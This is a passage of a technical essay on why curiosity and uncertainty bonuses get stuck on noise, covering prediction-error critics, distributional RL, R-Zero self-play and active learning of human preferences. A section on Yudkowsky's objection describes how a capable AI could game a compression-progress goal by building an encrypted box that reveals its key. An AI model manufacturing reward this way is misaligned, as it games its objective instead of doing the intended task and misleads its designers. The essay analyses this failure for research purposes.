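The same argument applies to learnable cells. A critic that kept up perfectly with the world model would predict the error after the next update rather than the error at the end of training. The average bonus would then equal the average fall in error per update, and the two methods would no longer differ. In the experiment, the critic's estimates for learnable cells rose and fell with the world model's errors.

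Even so, the bias did little harm in the grid. After 400 steps, the critic's average estimate for noisy cells was within 5% of the true floor of 7.07, and it stayed close afterwards. The leftover bonus for static was therefore probably no more than a few tenths, compared with initial errors of about 7 in the learnable half. That bonus could still matter late in training, when little is left to learn, and it may explain part of the gap between the 70.9% the agent achieved with the neural critic and the 95.3% it achieved with the true floor.

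The one-step agent also did better than the simple calculation predicts. If every update closed the same share of every gap, this agent should have ended up in the noise like the prediction-error agent, with an error of about 7 instead of 2.94. This may be because the training method, Adam, bases each update on an average of recent ones. Updates from a learnable pattern keep pointing in the same direction and add up, while those from static partly cancel out. Even so, according to the appendix, the one-step version gives noisy cells a spurious reward.

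Setting negative bonuses to zero lets some noise back into the bonus, as it can with aleatoric mapping agents, but this test is unlikely to reveal it. When the model predicts 0.5 for each black or white pixel, every frame of static is exactly the same distance from the prediction, so there are almost no fluctuations to clip. With most noise, the distance varies. For a single number with bell-curve noise, the average bonus would be about 30% of the floor, even if the critic knew the floor exactly.

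A designer could remove the bias from the training target by waiting until the agent next visits the cell. The error on that visit, measured before training, is a fair test of the earlier update, and the critic could learn to predict that error instead.

### Puzzles that come with a key

A good measure of progress gives an agent no reason to watch static. But a sufficiently capable agent might be able to manufacture progress.

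At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, science, art and humour. According to a live report by The New Atlantis (2009), his central claim was that what matters is the change in the number of bits needed to store one's experience as one learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later recalled that Schmidhuber also proposed gains in compression as the right goal to give an AI, arguing that this goal would lead it to do science and make art. The live report doesn't mention this proposal.

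Yudkowsky objected in the question session that the AI would score higher by building a box that chooses a secret key at random, uses it to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, displays the result, and then reveals the key.

Suppose the box encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key. If the cipher is strong, nobody without the key can tell the output from static, and the agent needs a million bits to store it. Once the agent has the key, it needs only those 128 bits and a short program for the cipher. This saves nearly a million bits, about the most any discovery could save on that much data. The box then encrypts the zeros again with a new key.

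None of the safeguards against noise rule this out, because the encrypted stream has real structure, the agent learns it, and the new model beats the old one when both are tested on the same history. The trick depends on the agent's limited computing power. An agent that could try every key would decode the stream before the box revealed the key, and would learn nothing from the reveal.

Some bonuses may be harder to exploit than others. Compression progress rewards the agent when the key arrives but doesn't penalize it when another million unreadable bits appear. In the 1991 system, the predicted error would rise while the box displayed encrypted data and fall once the key made the data readable. The system would penalize the agent for the rises, so the total bonus from one situation could never exceed the first predicted error, however many keys the box went through. Setting negative bonuses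 to zero would remove this limit. An agent might also get around it by building boxes different enough to count as new situations, if its confidence module predicts large errors for anything new.

Schmidhuber's 2008 paper, which predates the exchange, suggests part of an answer. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and that he would build in curiosity because it should help an agent with limited computing power when outside rewards are rare. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent with its tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. On this view, time spent on the encrypted box is wasted, and the outside reward should discourage it. How well it does so depends on how the designer weights the outside reward against the curiosity bonus.

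Schmidhuber has kept the central idea since then. *Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber and Herrmann, 2026) defines how interesting something is by the compression progress an agent can expect from engaging with it further. By this definition, a box that is about to reveal its key is extremely interesting.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against an AI whose only goal is compression progress and which can search widely for ways to achieve it. The objection is weaker for an agent in a simulated maze, which can't build an encryption device. Yudkowsky argues that a designer who thinks of science and art as ways to achieve a goal has not searched all the other ways, and that a powerful optimiser might.

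## Bonuses that confuse variable outcomes with uncertain ones

The bonuses so far reward an agent for learning about what it observes. A designer who cares only about the task can instead have the agent explore only to find out which actions bring the most extrinsic reward. Static on a screen then earns no bonus, because it doesn't affect the reward. But rewards can be random too, and an agent that mistakes a variable reward for an unknown one can get stuck in much the same way.

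### Two options and two bonuses

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 1, while option B gives 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. B's rewards have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.9. A is better by 0.1 per choice on average, but the agent has to discover this by trying both.

A common approach, called optimism, is for the agent to add a bonus to its estimate of each option's average and choose the option with the highest total. If the bonus is half the standard deviation, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35. B stays ahead forever, because trying it again doesn't make its outcomes less variable.

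The bonus should depend on how well the agent knows B's average. After n trials, its estimate of that average is typically off by the standard error, 0.9/√n. If the bonus is half the standard error, B scores about 0.945 after 100 trials. In fact its score falls below A's after 21 trials, and the agent leaves. Over 10,000 choices, the first bonus costs the agent about 1,000 and the second about 2. (These figures assume that the agent's estimates match the true values. In practice, luck makes it leave earlier or later.)

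The standard deviation measures aleatoric uncertainty about the next payment, and the standard error measures epistemic uncertainty about the average payment. A bonus based on the standard deviation makes B act like a noisy TV, because B's payments keep varying and so keep earning the bonus even after the agent has learned their average.

Even with a bonus based on the standard error, an agent can explore a noisy option for too long. Suppose option C also has an average reward of 0.9, but a standard deviation of 9. The agent now needs 2,025 trials before it prefers A, and loses about 200 in reward during those trials. It can reduce its uncertainty about C, but it loses more reward doing so than it gains from the answer.

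### Learning the whole spread of returns

An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates the average return of each action, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is. A common method stores quantiles, which are numbers that divide the possible returns into equally likely groups. For option B, half the quantiles settle at 0 and half at 1.8.

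Using the spread of these quantiles as an exploration bonus is risky, as Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*. Early in training, the quantiles are spread out partly because the agent hasn't learned their correct values. That part of the spread disappears with experience, but the part that comes from random returns remains.

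One experiment used ten options whose average payments were drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Payments from the best option had a standard deviation of 1, and payments from the others had a standard deviation of 5. Typically, the best option's average is about 1.5 and the worst's is about −1.5. If the agent adds the standard deviation of each option's payments to its average as a bonus, the best option scores 2.5 and the worst scores 3.5. The agent with this bonus did badly.

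Mavrin and colleagues' remedy is to multiply every bonus by

c × √(log t / t),

where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant. The error in an estimated quantile shrinks at about this rate as data accumulate. The new bonus did much better in the ten-option example. In the example with A and B, an agent with c = 0.5 would prefer B until about step 91.

But this formula shrinks the bonus for every option based on the total number of steps, not on how often the agent has tried that option. By step 10,000 (with c = 1), it has cut every bonus to 3% of its original size, even for an action the agent is trying for the first time. An agent that reaches a new room late in training would therefore get little encouragement to explore it. A standard error avoids this because it depends on the number of times the agent has tried each option.

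Mavrin and colleagues also measure the spread using only the upper half of the quantiles, since optimism depends on how good an action might be. This improved results in a test with lopsided rewards. The improvement is hard to explain, because the best option in that test had its long tail on the low side, so the new measure should have given it a smaller bonus than the others.

On 49 Atari games, the full method increased total rewards by an average of 483% over the same learner without the bonus. A few games can dominate an average, but the median score also improved, and the method did better in 12 of 14 hard games. So even a bonus that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can be useful, as prediction error was in ordinary games.

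### The better end of a chain

*Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2023) tests this decaying bonus on a chain of five states. The agent starts in the middle. Two steps to the left, it receives a reward very close to 10. Two steps to the right, it receives about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, for an average of 9. It should go left, but the agent with the decaying bonus kept going right. It learned the returns on the right accurately but went left too rarely to estimate the returns there well.

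Cho and colleagues suggest that by the time the agent began to try other actions, around step 20,000, its bonus had shrunk so much that it was no longer really exploring. But the bonus may instead have been too large. They set c to 50, which at step 20,000 still gives the right end a bonus of about 3.6 if the agent has estimated the spread correctly, while the left end is better by only 0.81 after discounting. Either way, a designer has to choose c without knowing how noisy the rewards are. With c = 50, the agent in the first example would prefer B for about three million steps.

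The simplest proposed remedy multiplies the bonus by a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, so that the agent seeks variable options at some steps and avoids them at others. If the bonus would otherwise be half the standard deviation, the agent chooses B about 41% of the time instead of always, so it keeps learning about both options. In the chain, this agent eventually found the better end.

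Cho and colleagues' main method gives random weights to the quantiles at each step and chooses the action with the highest weighted average. The weights become more equal over time, quickly enough that the agent's estimated averages provably converge to the right values. On 55 Atari games with sticky actions, the method's median score was 123% of the human level, compared with 93% for the same learner exploring by occasional random actions. Without sticky actions, the scores were 124% and 118%.

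Randomising removes the systematic preference for noise, but it doesn't direct the agent towards what it has yet to learn. Charpentier and colleagues compare two ways of choosing at random. The agent can sample one possible payment from each option, or it can sample one plausible average payment for each, which is known as Thompson sampling. Either way, it picks the option with the highest sampled value. With the first method, the agent chooses B half the time forever. With the second, it chooses B about 13% of the time after 100 trials and almost never after 1,000, so they expect the first method to learn more slowly.

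A bonus can also compare two learned distributions instead of measuring the width of one. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes a 2021 method whose bonus is a distance between quantile distributions. Such a bonus can vanish when the two distributions agree, even if both are wide.

### Weighing the loss against the information

Option C calls for a different calculation. The agent should ask how much it is likely to lose by trying an option, and how much it will learn in return. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a method called information-directed sampling, which chooses the action with the smallest value of

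(estimated loss)² / information gain.

The loss is the difference between the best option's average and this one's. The agent doesn't know either, so it estimates the loss cautiously, as the highest average that any option could plausibly have minus the lowest that this one could. The information gain, which has the same form as the *MaxInfoRL* bonus described earlier, is

log(1 + σ²/ρ²),

where σ² is the variance of the agent's belief about the option's average and ρ² is the variance of its payments.

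Suppose two options both have σ² = 1, but the payment variance is 1 for one and 100 for the other. A trial of the less noisy option gives about 0.69 units of information, and a trial of the noisier one gives about 0.01. The agent will choose the noisier option only if that option's estimated loss is at least eight times smaller. Optimistic bonuses and Thompson sampling would treat the two options alike because they depend only on the agent's belief about the average payment.

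With this method, an agent can also try one option to learn about another. In one of Nikolov and colleagues' examples, neighbouring options have similar average rewards but different amounts of noise. To learn about a noisy option, the agent tries a less noisy neighbour, even though it may give a lower reward.

For Atari games, they estimate σ² from the disagreement between several networks that predict average returns, and ρ² from a distributional learner. They report that combining the two can substantially outperform methods that model only one kind of uncertainty. They also point out that returns can vary even in a deterministic game because the agent's policy changes during training, so some of the estimated noise comes from the agent.

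For some standard classes of problem, the theoretical limit on the method's total loss only matches the best limit known for optimistic bonuses.

### Why noise cannot raise the best bonus

Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, asks what the ideal bonus would be. Piray considers an agent with a single option and the offer of a fixed salary. At each step, the agent can either take another payment from the option or retire permanently on the salary. The option is worth the salary at which the agent would be equally willing to do either. Piray shows that this salary equals the agent's current estimate of the option's average payment plus a bonus. The bonus reflects the value of learning more, since the agent can stay if the option turns out well and retire if it doesn't.

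Piray proves that this bonus never rises when the payments become noisier. The proof compares two copies of the same option. Both have the same underlying average at every step, but the second copy's payments contain extra noise that averages zero. An agent with the first copy can generate this noise, add it to each payment it sees, and retire when an agent with the second copy would. The two agents then earn the same on average. Since the first agent can always earn at least this much, and may do better by using the payments without the extra noise, the noisier copy can't be worth more. Piray credits Yao with this result for options whose average never changes, and extends it to averages that drift.

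Drift has the opposite effect. If the average itself moves at random, the bonus never falls when it moves faster. Noise makes the next payment less informative, while drift gives the agent something new to learn. The effect is visible in how far one more payment typically moves the agent's estimate:

(P + v) / √(P + v + s),

where P is the variance of the agent's current belief, v the variance that drift adds at each step and s the variance of the noise. With P = 1, this comes to:

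| | Little noise (s = 1) | Much noise (s = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No drift (v = 0) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Drift (v = 1) | 1.15 | 0.20 |

A payment that barely moves the estimate is unlikely to change the agent's decision, so there is less reason to pay for it.

The theorem assumes that the noise, the drift and the agent's beliefs all follow bell curves, and that the agent knows how large the noise and drift are. It also compares options that the agent is equally uncertain about. After the same number of trials, though, the agent will usually be more uncertain about the noisier option. Suppose P starts at 1 and there is no drift. After 100 payments, P has fallen to about 0.01 if s = 1, but only to 0.5 if s = 100. The next payment would typically move the estimate by 0.01 for the quieter option and by 0.05 for the noisier one. Giving the noisier option the larger bonus at this point can therefore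 be correct without contradicting the theorem.

Always picking the option with the highest salary is optimal if the options the agent doesn't choose stay as they are. If they keep drifting, this strategy may not be optimal, and the best policy is usually too hard to compute.

### What ignoring the cause of uncertainty costs

Piray also derives CAUSE, an approximate bonus that a computer can calculate directly. It decreases as noise increases and increases with current uncertainty. The table shows the average total loss over 200 discounted steps, compared with always knowing the best option. Every method was given the amount of noise and drift in each option.

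| Method | 4 options, different noise | 16 options, different noise | 4 options, different drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 84.5 | 180.0 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 104.8 | 239.6 | 141.8 |
| Optimistic bonus | 100.1 | 192.6 | 139.5 |
| Information-directed sampling | 87.5 | 144.1 | 115.4 |
| CAUSE | 74.0 | 144.0 | 103.3 |

Thompson sampling and the optimistic bonus did worse than no exploration when the options differed mainly in noise, but cut the loss by more than half when the options differed in drift. Information-directed sampling did slightly worse than no exploration with four noisy options but much better with sixteen. The optimistic bonus was two standard deviations of the agent's belief, and a smaller one might have wasted less time on noise.

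In another test, the agents had to work out for themselves how much of the variation was noise and how much was drift. An agent insensitive to noise attributed nearly all of the variation to drift and explored the noisy options 2.6 times as often as an agent that could estimate both. The noise-insensitive agent resembles the earlier one that wrongly believed a screen's average brightness was drifting and never stopped measuring it.

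### Choosing problems for a language model

The same confusion can arise when training a language model on problems such as maths questions. Many methods have the model attempt each problem several times and reinforce the attempts that do better than the rest. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so designers prefer problems that the model solves some of the time.

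If the model solves a problem with probability p, a natural score for the problem is p(1 − p). This is the variance of an attempt's outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p = 0.9.

Suppose the problem is to guess a fresh coin toss. The model succeeds half the time, so the problem gets the highest possible score, no matter how many attempts the model has made. An algebra problem that the model solves half the time gets the same score, although training might raise the model's success rate on it to 90%. Like the half-standard-deviation bonus for option B, p(1 − p) measures how variable the outcome is, not how much there is to learn.

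Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a system that uses a similar score to write its own training problems. It starts with two copies of one language model, a challenger and a solver, and repeats these steps:

1. The challenger writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. The system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The share of answers that match it is p̂.
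3. Training rewards the challenger with 1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|, minus a penalty if many questions in the same batch have similar wording.
4. The updated challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The system keeps those for which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree.
5. Training rewards the solver for giving the most common answer to these questions.

The system has no answer key, so p̂ measures how often the solver's answers agree rather than how often they are correct. If the solver is equally likely to answer "heads" or "tails", the more common answer appears on average about 6.2 times in ten. A coin-toss question would therefore earn the challenger an average reward of about 0.75 out of 1, before any penalty, and pass the filter 89% of the time. A question with three equally likely guesses would pass 99% of the time.

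The filter does remove questions on which the solver's answers are scattered. Huang and colleagues say these are often ambiguous or badly posed. Without the filter, one model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, and its maths average from 49.1 to 47.4. Removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the maths average to 45.8. That penalty would also discourage the challenger from always asking about coins, but it compares only the wording, so it might miss guessing games worded differently.

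### Falling label accuracy

The system worked well at first. A model with four billion parameters raised its maths average from 42.6 to 49.9. It reached only 45.0 with an untrained challenger, so rewarding uncertain questions seems to have helped. A model twice that size scored 53.7 with a trained challenger and 52.1 with an untrained one.

But the accuracy of the solver's most common answers, as judged by a stronger language model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. By then, training was rewarding a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions. Huang told the site that this was a fundamental problem for systems that train themselves.

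The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the challenger had learned to seek out noise, since harder questions would lower accuracy even if they all had clear answers. But the challenger's reward doesn't distinguish hard questions from unanswerable ones, so it wouldn't prevent a drift toward unanswerable questions.

With more rounds, performance eventually fell for models of every size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, while the model with 4 billion parameters improved for three rounds before declining. Wrong labels are a plausible cause, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

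A coin-toss question might not keep its high reward in this system, because the solver also changes. If training makes the solver answer "heads" every time, agreement rises to 100% and the challenger's reward falls to zero. The solver still can't predict the coin, but the system can't distinguish its consistency from learning.

An earlier system, *Absolute Zero* (2025), also has a model set its own problems, but these are coding tasks, and its stated aim is to choose the tasks the model can learn most from. Running the code gives a check that doesn't depend on the model's own answers. It could also expose many random tasks, since ten runs of a program that prints a fair coin toss have only a 1 in 512 chance of all agreeing. Most questions in ordinary language can't be checked this way. The check also didn't guarantee better results in the short run, since R-Zero's four-billion-parameter model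 beat the version trained with *Absolute Zero* by 49.9 to 46.4 in maths.

The later system *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, which helps only to the extent that the judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the solver. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on R-Zero to train a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. It criticises the uncertainty reward for measuring only how confused the solver is, not whether a question would teach the solver to use tools better.

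If a reliable answer key exists, a designer could instead reward the rise in the success rate, which is a form of learning progress. Like other progress bonuses, this one takes a lot of data to measure. The model would need about 200 attempts before training and 200 after for a rise from 50% to 60% to be twice the typical variation due to chance.

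## What noise does to agents that seek uncertainty about human values

For many tasks nobody can write down the extrinsic reward, so the agent has to learn what people want from their choices or answers. Designers often let such an agent, called a value learner, look for whatever it is most unsure about. The worry is that people could then become its noisy TV. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent prefers questions, or states of the world, where its estimate of what people want is uncertain.
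2. Asking can't remove all of this uncertainty, because people answer inconsistently, disagree with one another, or have no settled preference.
3. The agent's measure of uncertainty doesn't separate what asking can remove from what it can't.

If all three conditions hold, the agent keeps returning to questions or states from which it can learn nothing more. Asking a question is more like pressing the TV's remote control than watching a screen that flickers by itself, because the agent gets a random answer only when it asks.

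### Mugs and cleaning times

Suppose a household robot can ask its owner whether to set out the blue mug or the green one, and whether to clean in the morning or the evening. The robot expects noisy answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which much of the research on learning from comparisons uses, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)),

where u is how much the person values each option. If the values are equal, the person picks at random. A gap of 2.94 makes the person choose the better option 95% of the time.

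Under every hypothesis the robot considers, its owner values the two mugs equally. For cleaning, it has two equally likely hypotheses. The owner prefers mornings under one and evenings under the other, with a gap of 2.94 in each case.

| | Mugs | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each answer, before asking | 50% | 50% |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty left if the robot knew the true hypothesis | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
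| Information gain from the answer | 0 | 0.71 bits |

The answers to the cleaning and mug questions both start at 1 bit of uncertainty, so a robot that always asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict could begin with either. One answer about cleaning makes the robot 95% sure of its owner's preference, and its uncertainty about the next cleaning answer falls to 0.45 bits. Its uncertainty about the next mug answer stays at 1 bit, so from then on it asks only about mugs, and the 5% chance that it has the cleaning time wrong never shrinks.

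A robot that ranks questions by information gain never asks about the mugs. A second answer about cleaning provides 0.17 bits, and if the first two answers match, a third provides 0.01 bits.

### Systems that seek out disagreement

Some real systems seek uncertainty about human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better behaviour. Three neural networks learned to predict these choices, and their average served as the agent's reward. To select which pairs to show people, the system drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most.

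In principle, this measure passes the mug test, because three networks that all predict 50% don't disagree, so the question scores zero. Yet in some tasks the method did worse than choosing pairs at random. Human inconsistency can't explain this, because the comparison used synthetic answers that followed the true reward exactly. Christiano and colleagues call their method a crude approximation and say that a system should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information.

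Unanswerable questions can still recur in this design. People could say that two clips were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. An "equally good" answer enters the training data and pulls all three networks' predictions towards 50%. The system discards "can't compare" answers, so the networks may keep disagreeing about those clips, and the system may keep selecting similar pairs. The experiments don't measure how often this happens.

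An agent can also go looking for states where it is unsure of people's preferences. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call their method RUNE. It trains three reward models on people's comparisons and gives the agent, at each step,

total reward = average predicted reward + β × standard deviation of the three predictions.

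The weight β starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed percentage at every step. On simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and doors, adding this bonus raised the final success rate in 12 of 14 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two. In a task of sweeping an object into a hole, for example, the rate rose from 80% to 100% with 10,000 questions. Each figure averages five runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. RUNE also learned faster than agents with bonuses for prediction error or for disagreement between world models.

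These experiments do not test the second premise, because the teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The method is still relevant to that premise because visiting a state does not reveal what people think of it. The reward models change only when new answers arrive, so any disagreement left between them when the budget of questions runs out is permanent. After that, the bonus fades only because its weight shrinks, halving every 700 to 70,000 steps depending on the setting.

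Reward models can disagree even when the teacher's answers are perfectly consistent. Suppose one model gives every state twice the reward that another does. Both models rank every pair of clips the same way, so a teacher who always chooses the better clip can't show which model is right. Yet the models disagree most about the states with the largest rewards. Liang and colleagues limit this problem by keeping all predictions between −1 and 1. With a starting weight of 0.05, this also keeps the bonus below about 0.06 per step, so the bonus could hold the agent only where the learned rewards are nearly equal.

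### How much asking can settle

People do give noisy answers. In the kind of data used to train language models, two labellers typically agree on which of two texts is better only 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024). If every labeller picked the generally preferred text with the same probability, that probability would be between 72% and 85%. A single answer would then give at most 0.15 to 0.40 bits about which text people prefer, compared with 0.71 for the cleaning question.

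The same person may also answer differently on different days. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices a day for ten days, and six of the comparisons came up every day. On some of these six, participants departed from their most common choice 10% to 18% of the time, and they seemed to vary more on comparisons they found difficult. The importance many participants gave to features such as years waiting also changed from session to session.

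But an agent can still learn a preference from noisy answers. If each answer is right 72% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 25 answers is right about 99% of the time. The next answer remains hard to predict, even as the preference behind it becomes clear. The second premise therefore holds in full only where people have no preference, or where their answers can't reveal what the agent needs to know.

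Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this last case exists. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention a grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the students come from richer families and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Students then gain 1.2 units on average if the chatbot mentions it. If the poorer students gained only 1 unit, students would lose 0.6 on average. In both cases, 80% of students prefer an answer without the grant, so the comparisons are identical. They show that no method that learns from comparisons alone can always rank options by their average value, even with unlimited data. An agent that keeps collecting comparisons will therefore never learn whether mentioning the grant is better on average, though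 it might if it asked how much each student would gain.

### What the usual measures pick out

The third premise depends on how a system scores its questions, and some popular scores fail the mug test. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, examine one called volume removal. Each answer reduces the probability of the hypotheses that made it unlikely, and the score is the total probability that an answer is expected to remove before the robot rescales what is left to add up to 1. For a question with two answers, of probability p and 1 − p, this comes to

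2p(1 − p),

which is twice the earlier score for a language model's training problems, and so also peaks at p = ½.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. The answer halves the probability of every hypothesis, which is the most the robot can remove. Rescaling then restores the old beliefs exactly, so the robot learns nothing. The method often works in practice because the search for the highest score tends to stop at a more useful question.

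A question can be nearly as bad when its two options are only slightly different. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' examples, a robot thinks its owner's preferred speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but people can hardly tell the two speeds apart. If the value of a speed falls by one unit for every metre per second between it and the owner's favourite, the owner picks the closer speed only 55% of the time, and the answer gives the robot 0.007 bits of information. Asking about 2 or 8 gives about 0.76 bits.

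To fix this, the researchers choose questions by information gain, which favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. In four simulated tasks, this led to faster learning than volume removal. They then tested both methods on people, 15 in simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, while volume removal gave them several pairs they couldn't tell apart. In the two tasks where participants judged the final behaviour, they preferred what the robot had learned through information gain.

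Similar scores are used for language models. *CoAct* (2026) describes two standard rules for choosing which examples people should label. One picks the instructions where the model's output has the highest entropy, and the other picks the pairs where the model is least certain which answer people would prefer. The second rule can't distinguish mugs from cleaning times, because the model's forecast is 50% for both. Other systems avoid this problem, such as the one in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), which uses the variation in the predicted chance of winning across plausible reward models. That variation is zero for the mugs.

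Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two active methods, using simulated people who weighed between 3 and 15 features. One method asks about the pair closest to a tie according to its current model, and the other chooses pairs by information gain. When the simulated people made random errors after weighing the options, information gain still beat random questions, even at high levels of noise. The near-tie method beat random questions when there was little noise and did about as well as them when there was a lot.

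When the noise was in the preferences themselves, so that people weighed the features a little differently each time, both active methods did no better than choosing at random at almost every noise level. Choosing by information gain is therefore not a complete defence, because its estimates assume a particular kind of noise and real people may produce another.

Two smaller results suggest that noise may not always be the main problem. In *MORAL* (2022), the agent learned slightly more from questions chosen by volume removal, even with 30% of the answers random, than from randomly chosen questions with no noise in the answers. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each answered 100 questions about a simulated maze. Choosing 15 questions by disagreement between models did slightly worse than choosing at random for individual people,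 but slightly better when the researchers pooled all 600 answers. Pooling adds any disagreement between the six people, so if noise had been the main problem, pooling should have made choosing by disagreement do worse compared with choosing at random. The paper attributes the difference to the size of the pool, since an active method has less to gain when there are few questions to choose from.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

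For language models, active selection has often failed to beat random selection, but mostly for reasons other than noise. Melo and colleagues discuss an earlier attempt by Gleave and Irving, who used an ensemble to estimate the information gain from each comparison and found no benefit from choosing comparisons this way. Melo and colleagues blame poor uncertainty estimates and redundancy. Labelling happens in large batches, and choosing a batch with a score designed for one question at a time fills it with near-copies of the best question. A hundred copies of the cleaning question would score 71 bits in total, although together they can't reveal more than 1 bit.

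Melo and colleagues' method adds a second term to the score, which favours prompts unlike those already chosen. The method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on one set of human preferences and 68% fewer on another. The labels came from real people, who are inconsistent, so this level of noise doesn't prevent active selection from helping.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for active selection in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers without a separate reward model. Active selection gave little or no improvement over random selection in how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help in one unstable setting, which was training a small model called Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some runs with random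 selection lost much of the model's general ability. Average accuracy on standard tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points under two of the judges, but stayed almost unchanged with active selection.

This is weak evidence for the noisy-TV argument. Oh and colleagues' method picks prompts where the model's answers have high entropy, but then picks the pairs of answers that the model rates furthest apart in quality, so it tends to avoid near-ties. AI judges supplied all the labels, and no model had more than seven billion parameters. Oh and colleagues suspect that random selection does well because the model's own answers are already varied and informative.

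*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) found a selection rule that did help, which scores a prompt by how much the predicted preferences vary between pairs of answers. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest scores gave better results than training on the full set of human-labelled data. A prompt whose answers all look equally good scores zero, because every predicted preference is 50%. A high score requires clear differences between answers, not uncertainty as the name suggests, so this rule too would skip the mugs.

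### When the exact calculation gives zero

The most direct objection to the argument is that an ideal value learner would not make this mistake. It would value an answer by how much better it expects to act after hearing it. Suppose cleaning at the right time is worth 1 and cleaning at the wrong time is worth 0. The robot expects 0.5 if it guesses and 0.95 if it asks first, so the answer is worth 0.45. An answer about the mugs can't change what the robot should do, so it is worth nothing, and the robot should not ask if asking has any downside. Piray's proof that noise never raises the ideal bonus also supports this objection.

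A question can also have zero value even though its information gain is positive. Suppose people prefer the morning under every hypothesis, and the hypotheses differ only on whether 60% or 90% of answers will say so. Asking would help the robot tell the hypotheses apart, but it wouldn't change when the robot should clean. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) supports a similar distinction for classifiers. It found that choosing examples to label works best with a measure that counts only disagreement about which label is most likely.

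The argument therefore applies to approximations and misspecified models, but these include nearly every practical system. Exact calculation requires a correct model of how people answer, and Bıyık and colleagues list their dependence on such a model as a limitation. Suppose the owner has no preference about cleaning times, but neither of the robot's two hypotheses allows for this. Its beliefs will swing back and forth like those of the agent that thought a fair coin must be biased. Whenever the answers so far are evenly split, the robot expects to gain another 0.71 bits of information from the next one.

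This problem is easy to fix. If the robot also considers that its owner may not care, four evenly split answers make indifference 28 times as likely as either preference. Letting people say "about equal" helps too. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues simulated, a person with no preference gives this answer 46% of the time, and a person with a gap of 2.94 gives it 11%. The option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It is harder to protect an agent against kinds of noise its designer has not thought of.

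### Noise that is really disagreement

Another objection is that apparent noise in people's answers often isn't random. Suppose half of a robot's users always want it to clean in the morning and the other half always want evenings. The answers look like coin tosses unless the robot records who gave them, in which case it can ask each person once and predict all their later answers. As with the boiler door, whether the agent can reduce its uncertainty depends on what it can observe.

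A robot can often tell whether people have firm but different preferences or are choosing at random by asking ten of them the same two-option question twice, some time apart. If their preferences are firm, all ten will repeat their answers. If they are choosing at random, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's answers but doesn't reach the learner, including who is answering, what they were asked to judge, and what mood or mistake influenced them. Their method estimates a range of possible values for each option instead of a single value. They tested it on comparisons between chatbot answers, where labellers had judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. With one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data alone and 77%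 for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two together. The labellers were no less consistent in the mixed data, but their answers looked noisier because the learner didn't know which instruction each labeller had received.

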